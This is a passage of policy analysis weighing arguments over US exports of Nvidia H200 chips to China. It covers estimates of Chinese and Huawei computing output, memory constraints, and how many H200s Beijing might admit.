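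They can also argue that China needed the H200 less than opponents of the exports claimed. In March 2026, IFP estimated that a million H200s would give Chinese developers about four times the computing power China could produce that year. Chinese companies produced about as much computing power as a million H200s provide. But they relied partly on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, so this doesn't show that they can sustain that output. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce only about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia through 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese memory.

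Opponents of the exports can answer that the effect was small because Beijing refused the chips, not because the American policy was safe. About 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, and they could probably enter China without another American license. If Beijing admitted them all, the American lead in computing power added in 2026 would fall from 20 to about 13.

National totals also understate how much H200s would help with training. More than 40 percent of the computing power Huawei produced in 2026 came from the 950PR, which it designed mainly for processing prompts and recommendations. Huawei's better training chips, the 910C and 950DT, added about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Even the 200,000 H200s that Beijing was reportedly willing to allow would increase that amount by 40 percent, and 900,000 would nearly triple it. The H200's better software would make the real gain larger.
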